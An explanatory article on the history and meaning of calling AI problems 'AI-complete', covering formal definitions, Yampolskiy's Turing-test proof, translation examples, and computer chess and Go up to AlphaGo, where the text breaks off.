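# AI-completeness: tasks once thought to require general intelligence, and what became of them

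## What it means to call a problem AI-complete

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a problem AI-complete when they believe that solving it would require building a system with general intelligence. General intelligence means the ability to handle most kinds of intellectual task that people handle, including unfamiliar ones. Since the 1980s, researchers have applied the label to tasks such as understanding language, interpreting images, translating and reasoning with common sense. Computers now do several of these well, so researchers can check whether those tasks required general intelligence after all.

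The idea behind the label is much older than computers. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a machine that looked and acted like a human being from a real one. He granted that the machine might do many things as well as people do, or better. But he argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, and no machine could in practice hold enough arrangements to cope with everything that comes up in a life. Conversation was one of his two tests. A craftsman might build a machine that cries out when touched in a certain place, but not one that replies sensibly to whatever anyone says to it.

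Descartes therefore accepted that machines could master single tasks. Conversation is different because, although it looks like a single task, any subject can come up in it. People who use the label "AI-complete" believe the

 same is true of the problems it describes, and that doing any one of them properly requires everything else a mind can do. This idea may even descend directly from Descartes's. Alan Turing's 1950 paper proposed judging machines by whether they can pass for a person in written conversation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, there is archival evidence that Turing knew of Descartes's language test when he wrote the paper.

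The argument concerns what is possible in practice. It fails as pure logic, and the philosopher Ned Block gave the standard counterexample in 1981: a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible turn of a conversation of limited length and looks up the next one. It would talk like a person but have no intelligence. Nobody could build it because the table of replies would be far too large, which is roughly what Descartes said about the number of parts a machine would need. So a claim that a task needs general intelligence has to mean that no system anyone could build would do the task without it.

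### Where the term came from

Researchers made claims of this kind before the term "AI-complete" existed. In *An Intelligent Analyser and Generator for Natural Language* (1973), Wilks and Herskovits recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had argued in 1968 that no machine could translate a text unless it in some adequate sense understood it. Most early attempts at machine translation had ended badly. Wilks and Herskovits treated Minsky's argument as a requirement and presented their own program as the kind of understanding system he had called for.

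The term "AI-complete" dates from the 1980s and is usually credited to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo. *Fanya S. Montalvo*, a profile in the archive of the computer graphics association SIGGRAPH, lists Montalvo's affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The credit is plausible but thinly documented. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) repeats it, citing an online encyclopedia but no text by Montalvo. The earliest works that Yampolskiy lists as using the term are Erik Mueller's 1987 doctoral thesis and *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), a paper on AI and diplomacy by John Mallery of MIT.

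Mueller's subject was daydreaming. *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming* (Mueller and Dyer, 1985) describes DAYDREAMER, a program Mueller wrote with Michael Dyer. It combined a generator of imagined scenarios with a memory of past experiences. According to the theory behind it, daydreams help people rehearse plans, learn from failure, think creatively and regulate their emotions. In the thesis, Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem, arguing that a solution to any one problem of AI would bring solutions to all the others.

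The technology of the time made this view attractive. The commercial successes of the 1980s were expert systems, programs that apply many hand-written rules to a narrow subject. Mallery put their size at 300 to 15,000 rules and the time to build a moderately complex one at about two years. They worked in small, stable domains that their programmers could describe completely. Outside the range their programmers had anticipated, they failed suddenly and could not recover, a defect the field called brittleness. These systems closely resembled Descartes's machine, with rules in place of parts. Mallery also noticed that relatively simple programs could hold and apply specialist knowledge once someone had done the laborious work of writing it down, but that ordinary common sense remained "practically inscrutable". A task that drew on common sense at every step therefore seemed to need a different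 sort of system that did not yet exist, one that could learn about everyday domains on its own.

Most people learned the definition from the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang that Eric Raymond edited. The term was added in March 1991. Under the entry *AI-complete*, a problem qualifies if its solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the creation of human-level intelligence. Such a problem is, "in other words, just too hard". The examples are vision (a system that sees as well as a human) and natural language (a system that understands and speaks a language as well as a human). According to the entry, both may look like separate modules, but all attempts so far had failed because of the amount of context and "intelligence" the tasks seemed to require. Between the 1991 and 1993 versions, hardly anything changed except the year in brackets after "all attempts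 so far".

Stuart Shapiro's article on artificial intelligence in the 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* went further and gave reasons. Yampolskiy quotes them for four areas, and they are of very uneven quality:

- Natural language understanding. It requires encyclopedic knowledge, and "therefore" a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. The premise is reasonable. The conclusion needs more, since a system could know a great deal and still be unable to plan, or to learn a new skill.
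- Problem solving. Every area of AI consists of problems to be solved, so all of AI involves problem solving and search. This is true because of how broad the phrase is. It gives no reason to think that any particular problem is AI-complete.
- Knowledge representation and reasoning, which means storing knowledge explicitly and deriving further knowledge from it. Shapiro held the two together to be both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. That is a substantial theory of what intelligence is, and someone who thinks that skill or perception matters as much as explicit knowledge will reject it.
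- Vision, or image understanding. If one takes "interpreting" an image broadly enough, general intelligence may be needed to do it, and correct interpretation implies general intelligence. Here everything hangs on the "if". Naming the animal in a photograph is interpretation in a thin sense, and explaining why the people in it are embarrassed is interpretation in a much thicker one.

The same dependence on breadth appears in teaching material. *The main problem*, a 1998 lecture slide from the University of Washington, calls language understanding AI-complete because it involves planning, reasoning about physical systems, spatial reasoning and diagnosis, among other things. The slide then lists ways to make the problem easier, such as keeping to newspaper stories about earthquakes or accepting only simple commands. A research group could take on language understanding when it was limited to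 a subject like earthquakes.

### The analogy with NP-complete problems

The suffix "-complete" comes from computational complexity theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes as the branch of computer science that classifies problems by how hard they are to solve in practice. Theorists count a problem as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time, including many that nobody knows how to solve that fast.

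A reduction is a procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another, so that solving the second solves the first. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match can be reduced to the problem of satisfying a logical formula. Each region gets three statements: it is red, it is green, and it is blue. The formula requires that at least one of the three be true for every region and that no two neighbours share a colour. A program that finds which statements must be true to satisfy the formula therefore also finds a colouring. A map of 50 regions becomes a formula with 150 statements, and the conversion takes almost no time, so a fast method for satisfying formulas also gives a fast method for colouring maps.

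A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Richard Karp showed in 1972 that 21 well-known problems have this property. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. By analogy, "AI-complete" problems are supposedly a group of the hardest problems in AI, such that solving one would solve the others. "AI-hard" means at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, though in loose use people treat the two terms as synonyms.

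The borrowed term lacks reductions. Karp's problems have exact definitions, and anyone can check the conversions between them. The Jargon File entry gives no method for turning, say, the design of a bridge into a sequence of images to interpret. *Is Humor Truly AI-complete*, a popular explanation by the podcast Data Skeptic, says that a machine that can do one of these tasks could probably do them all "with a practical amount of tinkering", but a complexity theorist would want to see that tinkering spelled out. Yampolskiy and a few others have since tried to supply formal definitions. LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, observes in its short entry on the term that people mostly say "AI-complete" to convey how difficult a problem is.

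NP-completeness concerns every instance of a problem, including the hardest. Programs often solve the instances people care about quickly, even when no known method is fast on all of them. A translation program might likewise handle nearly everything its users give it and still fail on sentences a linguist has constructed to be difficult.

### Three claims under one label

When someone calls a task AI-complete, they may be making any of three claims. The requirement claim is that no system without general intelligence can solve the task. The equivalence claim is that a solution to the task could be turned into a general intelligence. The timing claim is that nobody will solve the task for a long time, or ever. The Jargon File makes the requirement claim with the word "presupposes" and the timing claim in the next sentence with "just too hard". Mueller's remark about daydreaming is an equivalence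 claim.

Each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose that only a general intelligence could prove a certain theorem, and that one does so next year. The requirement claim is true of this task. The equivalence claim is false because nobody can turn the proof, twenty pages of mathematics, into a general intelligence, and the timing claim is false because the proof came soon. Now suppose that next year someone builds a program that can write any other program to order but can do nothing else. Only the equivalence claim holds, because the program came soon and isn't generally intelligent, but its owner could order a generally intelligent program from it. (A program that can write any other may be impossible, but the example only has to be coherent.) Only the timing claim holds for perfect play in chess, from the opening position to the end of the game. A simple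 program that tries every line would eventually find it, and the resulting table of moves would have no other use, but there are so many positions that nobody is likely ever to finish the search.

People have tended to conclude that a task won't be solved soon because it requires general intelligence. This assumes that general intelligence is a long way off, an assumption hardly anyone in 1991 would have bothered to state. Without it, a task could require general intelligence and still be solved in a few years.

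### Narrow systems, general models and general intelligence

Testing the requirement claim depends on knowing what sort of system did the task. A narrow system is built or trained for a single task or a small family of tasks and is useless outside them. The usual example is a chess program. A narrow system is not necessarily weak, since the best chess programs beat every human player.

A general model is a single trained model that can do many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. DeepMind's Gato, presented in 2022, played video games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. The most important general models today are large language models. These are neural networks that developers train to predict text, using a very large and varied collection of it, and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason. A general model need not have general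 intelligence, because general intelligence, by definition, also includes competence at tasks beyond any fixed list.

From the start, people have disagreed about where the boundary lies. Mallery remarked in 1988 that AI had no generally accepted definition of intelligence and that many leading figures declined to offer a working one. Two people can agree on every test result for a language model and still disagree about whether it has general intelligence.

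That disagreement affects what a success proves. If a narrow system does a task, the requirement claim about that task was false. If a general model does it, the timing claim has failed or soon will, but anyone who credits the model with general intelligence can still hold that the task required it. The equivalence claim is harder to test than either, because it could be true even though nobody has turned a translation program into a general intelligence.

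These claims matter because general intelligence in machines may be dangerous to build, and many of the benefits people hope to get from it are specific things, such as a diagnosis, a translation or a new drug. If the requirement claim is false of a valuable task, people might get the benefit without building a general intelligence, and a society that preferred to wait would give up less by waiting. If the claim is true, the choice is harder, because refusing to build the system means giving up the benefit. The equivalence claim matters too, because a narrow system that anyone could turn into a general intelligence with a little work would not be much safer than one.

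## Attempts to prove that a problem is AI-complete

Since 2003, several computer scientists have tried to define AI problems precisely enough to allow proofs like Karp's. Yampolskiy went furthest, offering a proof that the Turing test is AI-complete. The proof more or less works, but only for a version of the test so broad that the result has little bearing on any real conversation.

### Hardness by agreement

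The first proposal came out of computer security. In *CAPTCHA* (2003), von Ahn, Blum and colleagues wanted tests that would let people into a website and keep automated programs out, so they needed a precise way to say that a task is hard for machines. They defined an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over them, and a function that gives the correct answer to each instance. For reading distorted words, the instances are pictures, the distribution fixes how often each picture comes up, and the function gives the word in the picture. Some fraction of people must be able to reach a stated accuracy, even if it takes them hundreds of years, because the definition sets no time limit for people.

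A program solves the problem if it reaches the stated accuracy within a time limit. The problem is hard if no current program does so and the AI community agrees that such a program is hard to find.

The last condition depends on opinion, as von Ahn and colleagues admitted. They pointed out that cryptography also rests on shared beliefs, such as the belief that nobody can factor very large numbers quickly. They also thought that nobody could prove anything stronger. If the brain is a mechanism, it is itself a program that passes every test people can pass, so no proof could show that such a program is impossible. They asked readers not to inspect the definition "with a philosophical eye".

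A hard AI problem in this sense stops being hard once someone publishes a good enough program. The definition therefore captures something like the timing claim, but has no bearing on whether a solution needs general intelligence. Von Ahn and colleagues expected such problems to be solved. They wrote that most AI problems that had been precisely stated and publicised had eventually been solved, and gave chess as their example.

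"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" gives real reductions. Anyone with a program that beats one of its tests can use it to build a program that solves the underlying problem, such as recovering an image after a random distortion. But each reduction links one test to one problem, so the paper doesn't show how to turn a program that reads distorted words into one that translates.

### Measuring the human share of the work

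Theorists usually study computation with the Turing machine, an idealised computer. They sometimes give it an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind in a single step, to see what else would become easy if those questions were. In *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, Shahaf and Amir (2007) use a human as the oracle. In the simplest version of their model, the human answers at once and is always right. Yampolskiy describes their refinements, in which the human needs time, is right only with some probability, or does better when paid.

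The difficulty of a problem then becomes a pair of quantities, the human's work and the machine's work, each depending on the size of the input. *AI-Completeness* (Šekrst, 2020) gives two examples. For reading printed text, the human's work is probably constant, so a longer text means more work only for the machine. For a Turing test of *n* sentences, both the human's and the machine's work grow in proportion to *n* if the person remembers the conversation. If not, the machine has to resend the whole conversation each time, so a 20-sentence test requires sending 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 sentences instead of 20. The machine's work then grows with the square of *n*, and so does the human's if reading time counts.

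Treating the person as an oracle is a sensible way to compare methods of dividing labour between people and machines. *Toward complexity measures for systems involving human computation* (Crouser, Hescott and Chang, 2014) later used a human oracle to analyse several existing systems of that kind. The model is a much weaker guide to which problems need general intelligence, because it doesn't account for what the person is doing. Deciphering a smudged letter and settling a difficult point of law each count as one call to the oracle.

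In 2010, Demasi, Szwarcfiter and Cruz proposed one class for problems that require human-level intelligence and another for problems at least as hard as those, according to Yampolskiy's summary. Because the first class is defined by that requirement, deciding whether a problem such as translation belongs in it would take evidence from outside the definition.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy's human oracle takes in a string of text and returns another. The main version, HumanBest, can do anything that any human mind can do, so it has the skills of every mathematician and every translator at once. (A second version, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds.) Four definitions follow:

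- An AI problem is any problem that the human oracle can solve.
- A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and some polynomial-time procedure converts every other AI problem into it.
- A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it in polynomial time. People need not be able to solve it.
- A problem is AI-easy if a computer could solve it in polynomial time with the help of an oracle for some AI problem.

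The first definition is very broad. Adding two small numbers is an AI problem, because people can do it.

To show that the Turing test is AI-complete, Yampolskiy has to prove that the human oracle can pass it and that every AI problem can be converted into a Turing test. The first follows from the definitions, since the test requires human-like performance and the oracle produces it. For the second, every AI problem has an input string and an output string, so the judge can ask the input as a question and expect the output as the answer. This conversion only copies text, so it runs in polynomial time.

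Yampolskiy's result follows almost entirely from its definitions. When a theorist turns a map into a logical formula, the reduction unexpectedly shows that two problems with nothing obvious in common are related in difficulty. In Yampolskiy's reduction, the first problem was already part of the second, because a judge in an unrestricted Turing test may ask anything, including every question people can answer. The reduction therefore shows that a machine able to answer all of those questions could do every task that people can do in writing, which is true but which hardly anyone would have denied.

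A real judge has time for perhaps a few dozen questions, and a machine only has to handle the kinds of questions judges ask. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, is even further from the unrestricted test. Anyone who had the items in advance could answer them from a stored table, much as Block's imaginary machine holds a conversation.

The proof also treats the Turing test as an examination, but the machine has to pass for a person, and most people asked to prove a difficult theorem say they can't. In Turing's 1950 paper, the imagined contestant declines to write a sonnet. HumanBest would do badly if it showed everything it could do, because no single person has the knowledge of every expert alive. For the reduction to work, the judge must insist on correct answers and reject excuses that any normal person would give.

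An earlier formal treatment similarly depended on its premises. Bradford and Wollowski (1994) described the Turing test as an interactive proof, a procedure in which one party questions another to check a claim. They concluded that the test can tell humans from machines if human intelligence includes everything machine intelligence can do and no bounded machine can simulate human intelligence. These conditions already assume much of the difference that the test is meant to detect.

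### Question answering, speech, programming and chess

Taking the Turing test to be AI-complete, Yampolskiy could show that other problems were too by reducing the test to them. For question answering, he passes each of the judge's remarks to a question-answering oracle and returns its answers as the contestant's replies. The questions must be able to rely on information from earlier ones, or the machine couldn't handle a remark such as "Why do you think so?" Without that allowance, he wrote in 2012, existing machines such as IBM's quiz-playing system Watson could readily solve the problem.

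The reduction from question answering to speech understanding uses text-to-speech software to read each written question aloud. A program that understands speech as well as a person does can then answer it. The reduction works only if "understanding" includes answering the question, not just transcribing it.

Yampolskiy defines programming as turning a description in ordinary language into a program that meets all the stated and unstated requirements. A contestant with a programming oracle could pass a Turing test by asking it, for each remark, to write a program that responds as an average human would. The program only has to print one suitable sentence, so all the difficulty is in choosing that sentence. Programming includes this difficulty because a programming assignment can mention anything. Yampolskiy classed programming as AI-hard rather than AI-complete because it includes assignments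 that people are not known to be able to complete, such as writing a program that passes the Turing test.

He excluded chess because a starting position on a standard board can hold only a limited amount of information, so most questions cannot be written as chess positions. He found it unsurprising that chess had been one of AI's great successes. The exclusion is correct under his definitions, but it has nothing to do with how hard chess is to play well. The same reasoning would exclude every Turing test that anyone could run, because a conversation with a word limit can also hold only a limited amount of information, though far more than a chess position.

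### A translation that depends on a theorem

An invented example shows the same thing for translation. An English text states a theorem that nobody has yet proved or disproved, then continues: "If the theorem is true, the doctor is Anna. If it is false, the doctor is Peter. The doctor arrived." To translate the last sentence into German, a translator must first prove or disprove the theorem, because German has *die Ärztin* for a female doctor and *der Arzt* for a male one. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) mentions this pair of words as a case where a translator must first work out whom a pronoun refers to.

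Any other yes-or-no question could replace the theorem. If a program translated every text correctly, its user could write a question into the story about the doctor, run the program and get the answer from the gender of the translated noun. This is a proper reduction, and it shows that translating every text correctly is at least as hard as answering any yes-or-no question.

The story is an extreme case of a recipe in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016). Whenever the target language requires a distinction that the source language leaves out, a writer can compose a sentence in which the reader has to infer it from background knowledge, as people do without noticing. In one of Davis's examples, two men knock on the door of two women's apartment, "but they did not answer". French needs the feminine *elles* for "they", because the people who fail to answer a door are the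 ones inside. If the wording is instead "they did not get an answer", French needs the masculine *ils*.

But the reasoning in the doctor example also implies that no computer could translate every text, no matter how intelligent it was. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A writer can put such questions into the story too, and human translators couldn't always answer them either. On Yampolskiy's definitions, translation in this strict sense is therefore AI-hard, like programming, but not AI-complete, because the human oracle fails at it.

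Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, proved a related result about translating mathematics into Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. In their example, a textbook defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a given equation containing *n* has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1) and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *r* does not exist and the remark has no faithful translation. No program can decide for every such equation whether *r* exists, even with access to a device that solves the halting problem.

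A careless translator can write a Lean statement about a number that doesn't exist without noticing. Lean's standard command for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The equation *x* + *y* = *n* always has a solution, so there is no smallest *n* for which it has none, but a translation that uses the command passes Lean's check and gives that number as 0. Human translators have more acceptable ways to avoid a difficulty. A translator into German who doesn't know a doctor's sex could write *ärztliche Hilfe traf ein* ("medical help arrived"), which leaves it unspecified, and most readers would be satisfied.

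*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) describes the general dilemma for anyone who defines general intelligence as the ability to solve every problem. An unrestricted range of tasks includes problems that no computer can solve, but once the range is restricted, the definition depends entirely on which tasks are included. For translation, someone has to specify which texts the program must handle. In hotel websites, contracts and news reports, the gender of a noun almost never depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics.

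### Worst cases and typical cases

Deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is NP-complete, but a computer can do it quickly if every condition in the formula involves at most two statements. Colouring a map with two colours instead of three produces formulas of this easy kind. Each region is red or blue, and no two neighbours can share a colour, so choosing a colour for one region determines the colours of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, and so on.

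Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, made the same point against a more ambitious argument. Van Rooij and colleagues had claimed to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. Guerzhoy objected that their proof covers arbitrary data, some of which is impossible to learn from efficiently, whereas data about human behaviour is highly structured. If the proof worked for human behaviour, it would also work for labelling the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks had already learned to do. Guerzhoy did not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, only that nobody had shown the opposite.

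The definition from von Ahn and colleagues avoids this mistake because it includes a probability distribution. A program solves a problem if it does well on instances drawn from that distribution, so a text about doctors and theorems counts in proportion to its frequency. The drawback is that "translation" no longer names a single problem, since translating news reports, poems and a linguist's trick sentences are three different problems. Someone who calls translation AI-complete should say which one they mean, and most people who have used the term have not.

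### Would a solution be a general intelligence?

Šekrst raises a different doubt, about whether solving an AI-complete problem would demonstrate understanding. Unlike von Ahn and colleagues, Šekrst thinks that definitions of AI problems deserve philosophical scrutiny. The argument draws on John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese follows instructions for manipulating Chinese characters and produces replies that pass for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. A computer that solved an AI-complete problem might also be manipulating symbols without understanding them, so its success would not settle whether it had "strong AI" in the sense of real understanding.

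This objection disputes the machine's understanding, not its range of abilities. The Jargon File used "strong AI" for human-level intelligence, whereas Searle used it for the view that a suitably programmed computer has a mind. If general intelligence is purely a matter of ability, a machine with a wide enough range of abilities has it, even if it understands nothing. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires understanding can reject the equivalence claim for every problem, whatever tests of ability show. Šekrst reports that Yampolskiy later proposed a separate class of "consciousness-complete" problems for reproducing the inner states of a human mind.

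Šekrst is more optimistic about computational difficulty. People do well at the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of points. The yes-or-no version of the problem is NP-complete. In one experiment, people's routes came close to the best known ones, though nobody thinks they had a fast method for every case. Šekrst argues that machines might likewise reach strong AI with approximate solutions, and asks why anyone should demand more of them than of people.

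## Chess and Go

Chess long looked like a good test of intelligence because people play it well without any fast method of finding the best move. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, argued in *Chess Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Their claim was about how much such a machine would reveal, and it leaves open whether the machine could do anything else.

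The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), plainly stating the requirement claim in one of ten speculations about the future of AI. He doubted that a program that could only play chess would ever beat everyone at it. Programs that good, he thought, would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might turn down a game by saying, "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", to look at what one is doing from outside, and that nobody can confine a program with that ability to a single subject.

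Some of the people who knew most about computers had never believed that chess required general intelligence. In "Chess", a 1953 essay that the philosopher Jack Copeland reprints in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing listed several things one might ask of a machine. These included playing a reasonably good game of chess and answering questions so well that nobody could tell its answers from a person's, which he called "unconnected with chess". He wrote out rules for choosing moves and worked through a game with them by hand. The rules lost to a weak player in 29 moves, and Turing annotated two of their worst moves "Heads in the sand!" But he saw no reason why a program should not outplay its author, since speed alone might let it look a move further ahead.

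In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950), the founder of information theory, chose chess as a problem for computers because its moves and goal are sharply defined. He also noted that people generally thought skilful play required thinking, so if a computer played well, they would have to either admit that a machine could think or narrow what they meant by "thinking".

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known forecast in a 1957 speech, predicting that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. It took forty years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the speech at length. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked Simon for the source, in an exchange headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon replied that he considered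 the predictions highly successful and would make them again, adding that some people never seem to learn.

### How Deep Blue worked

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used a method that Turing and Shannon had both sketched. The program builds a game tree by listing its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. Shannon estimated that a full tree for chess would contain about 10¹²⁰ lines of play. A machine that examined a million lines a second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

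The program therefore stops after some number of moves and estimates how good each position is with a formula called an evaluation function. In Shannon's example, slightly condensed, each side gets a score of its own:

*S* = 200*K* + 9*Q* + 5*R* + 3(*B* + *N*) + *P* − 0.5*W* + 0.1*M*

*K*, *Q*, *R*, *B*, *N* and *P* are the numbers of a side's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. *W* is the number of its badly placed pawns, and *M* is the number of its legal moves. The value of the position is White's score minus Black's. If White has an extra knight, Black has two extra pawns, and White has 30 legal moves to Black's 35, the formula gives 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5, a slight advantage to White. The formula makes sense only in quiet positions, because halfway through an exchange of queens one side appears nine points ahead for a single move.

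The program then works backwards from these estimates, assuming that each side plays its best move. In a small tree that Shannon drew, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will choose the reply with the lowest value. The lowest values after White's three moves are +1, −7 and −6, so White's best move is the first.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program get the same answer with less work. Suppose the program has examined all three replies to White's first move and found that the move is worth +1. The first reply it examines to the second move is worth −7. Black can now hold White to −7 or worse, so White will not play this move, and the other two replies don't matter. If the first reply to White's third move turns out to be worth −6, the program can drop that move too, having examined five positions instead of nine.

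The number of positions that pruning skips grows quickly with search depth. With *b* moves in every position and an even number *d* of moves to look ahead, a full search examines *b*ᵈ final positions. Pruning cuts this to 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 if the program always tries the best moves first. For 35 moves per position and a depth of eight, that is about 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion. If the program tries moves in the worst order, pruning skips nothing, so programmers put a lot of effort into guessing which moves to try first. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* credits the technique to Newell and Simon and, independently, to three other people.

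Human masters search much more selectively. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked them to think aloud over positions, and in one typical case, described in Shannon's *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), the master considered 44 positions in all. Shannon hoped that programs could become selective too. Many programmers spent years trying to achieve this, but a program that discards moves early sometimes discards the one that matters. The encyclopedia article *Computer Chess and Search* recounts how Belle, a machine built for chess, won a playoff convincingly by searching deeper than a rival with more chess knowledge. Cray Blitz, the world computer champion of 1983, began as a selective program, but its programmers dropped the approach when they got a faster computer.

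Deep Blue took this approach as far as hardware then allowed. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) recalled that one of his original goals in designing Deep Blue's predecessor was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster. By 1997 Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 in February 1996. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by two games to one, with three draws, as the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997) reported.

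### A next move of extraordinary quality

Hofstadter was wrong that a program would need general intelligence to beat the best chess player in the world, since a program that only played chess could do it. Ernest Davis had already concluded this after the 1996 match, although Kasparov won it. His *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* points out how little Deep Blue could do even within chess. It had no concept of a strategy or a fork, and it could not answer "What is checkmate?" or say whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. It could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

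Davis nevertheless thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, that a reasoner who can abstract can create and adapt in ways that one without the ability cannot. Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step outside the game, work out where the machine was weak and steer towards those positions. Davis thought a later program might be too strong for this to help, but argued that the deeper point would still hold. The 1997 result does not refute that argument, which is about what general intelligence is good for. Hofstadter had relied on the stronger claim that nobody could reach the top of chess without general intelligence.

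In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won just one game against Kasparov, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Shannon had foreseen this response 46 years earlier. The response is reasonable if the evidence has changed someone's mind about chess, but it means that the intuition that a task obviously takes thought had been a poor guide.

The hope that a chess machine would explain human thought was also disappointed. Copeland judges that the projects leading to Deep Blue taught researchers little or nothing about how people think, and that computer chess has improved since Turing's day mostly because of faster hardware. He repeats Noam Chomsky's remark that a computer beating a grandmaster is about as interesting as a bulldozer winning a weight-lifting competition. In the 1990s, Time's *Can Machines Think?* described it as dogma in AI that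 the "simple" things were the hardest for computers, so a machine might play great chess and be hopeless at small talk.

### Why the same method failed at Go

People who thought chess had been too easy a test could point to Go, in which two players take turns placing identical stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. Two months after Kasparov's defeat, The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) reported that the best Go programs were still weak. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a fan of the game, thought a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat all of them within a few months. He said it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". According to the article, a computer victory over a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was truly becoming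 as good as the real thing.

Go was harder for computers than chess partly because it has more possible moves. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and a Go player has about 200. Looking four moves ahead means considering 1.5 million positions in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. To look fourteen moves ahead, even with pruning, a Go program would have to examine about ten thousand trillion positions, which would take a machine as fast as Deep Blue a year and a half for a single move.

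The lack of an evaluation function was worse, because without one the year and a half would be wasted. Chess pieces have rough values that a program can add up. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether their group is "alive", meaning the opponent can never capture it, or "dead", meaning nothing can save it. A single stone can decide which. Strong players can tell by recognising patterns, but nobody knew how to write that skill down.

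David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs of the time, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go" and said a program would have to "play smart like a person". His own program used some 1,100 patterns and about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking weak groups, to cut the 200 possible moves to five or ten. This was the expert-system approach of the 1980s, and it shared the usual weakness of such systems, which was that people had to write down all the knowledge.

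### Monte Carlo tree search

The next advance, in about 2005, required hardly any knowledge of Go. To judge a position, a program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, records the winner, and repeats this many thousands of times. If random play wins 73% of the time after one move and 54% after another, the first move is probably better. A finished game of Go is easy to score, so the program needs no evaluation function.

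IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, by programmers who had worked on the game at the University of Alberta, explains how this becomes Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeats four steps for as long as it has time:

1. It goes down the tree it has built so far, choosing a branch at each level, until it reaches the edge.
2. From there it plays a random game to the end.
3. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position it passed through on the way down.
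4. It adds a new position to the tree.

When choosing a branch, the program has to balance promising moves against neglected ones. One common rule gives each move the score *w*/*n* + *c*√(ln *N*/*n*), where *w* is the number of wins in the *n* games that began with that move, *N* is the total number of games and *c* is a constant. Suppose that after 100 games one move has 48 wins from 80, and another has 11 from 20. With *c* = 1 their scores are about 0.84 and 1.03. The program tries the second move next, despite its lower winning rate, because that move has been tried less often. Over time the tree grows deep along good lines and stays shallow elsewhere.

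In August 2009 the Alberta program Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, a leading professional, without a handicap on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, programs of this kind reached the level of strong amateurs. Fotland had been right about exhaustive search, but playing like a person was not the only alternative, since a program that played out random games had overtaken the ones built on human knowledge.

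### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, kept the tree search and added two neural networks. DeepMind trained the policy network on games between strong human players to predict which move an expert would choose, so the search could focus on a few candidates. It trained the value network on games AlphaGo played against itself to estimate who would win from a given position, which gave Go programs the evaluation function they had always lacked. During a match, AlphaGo judged positions by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a quick simulated game.

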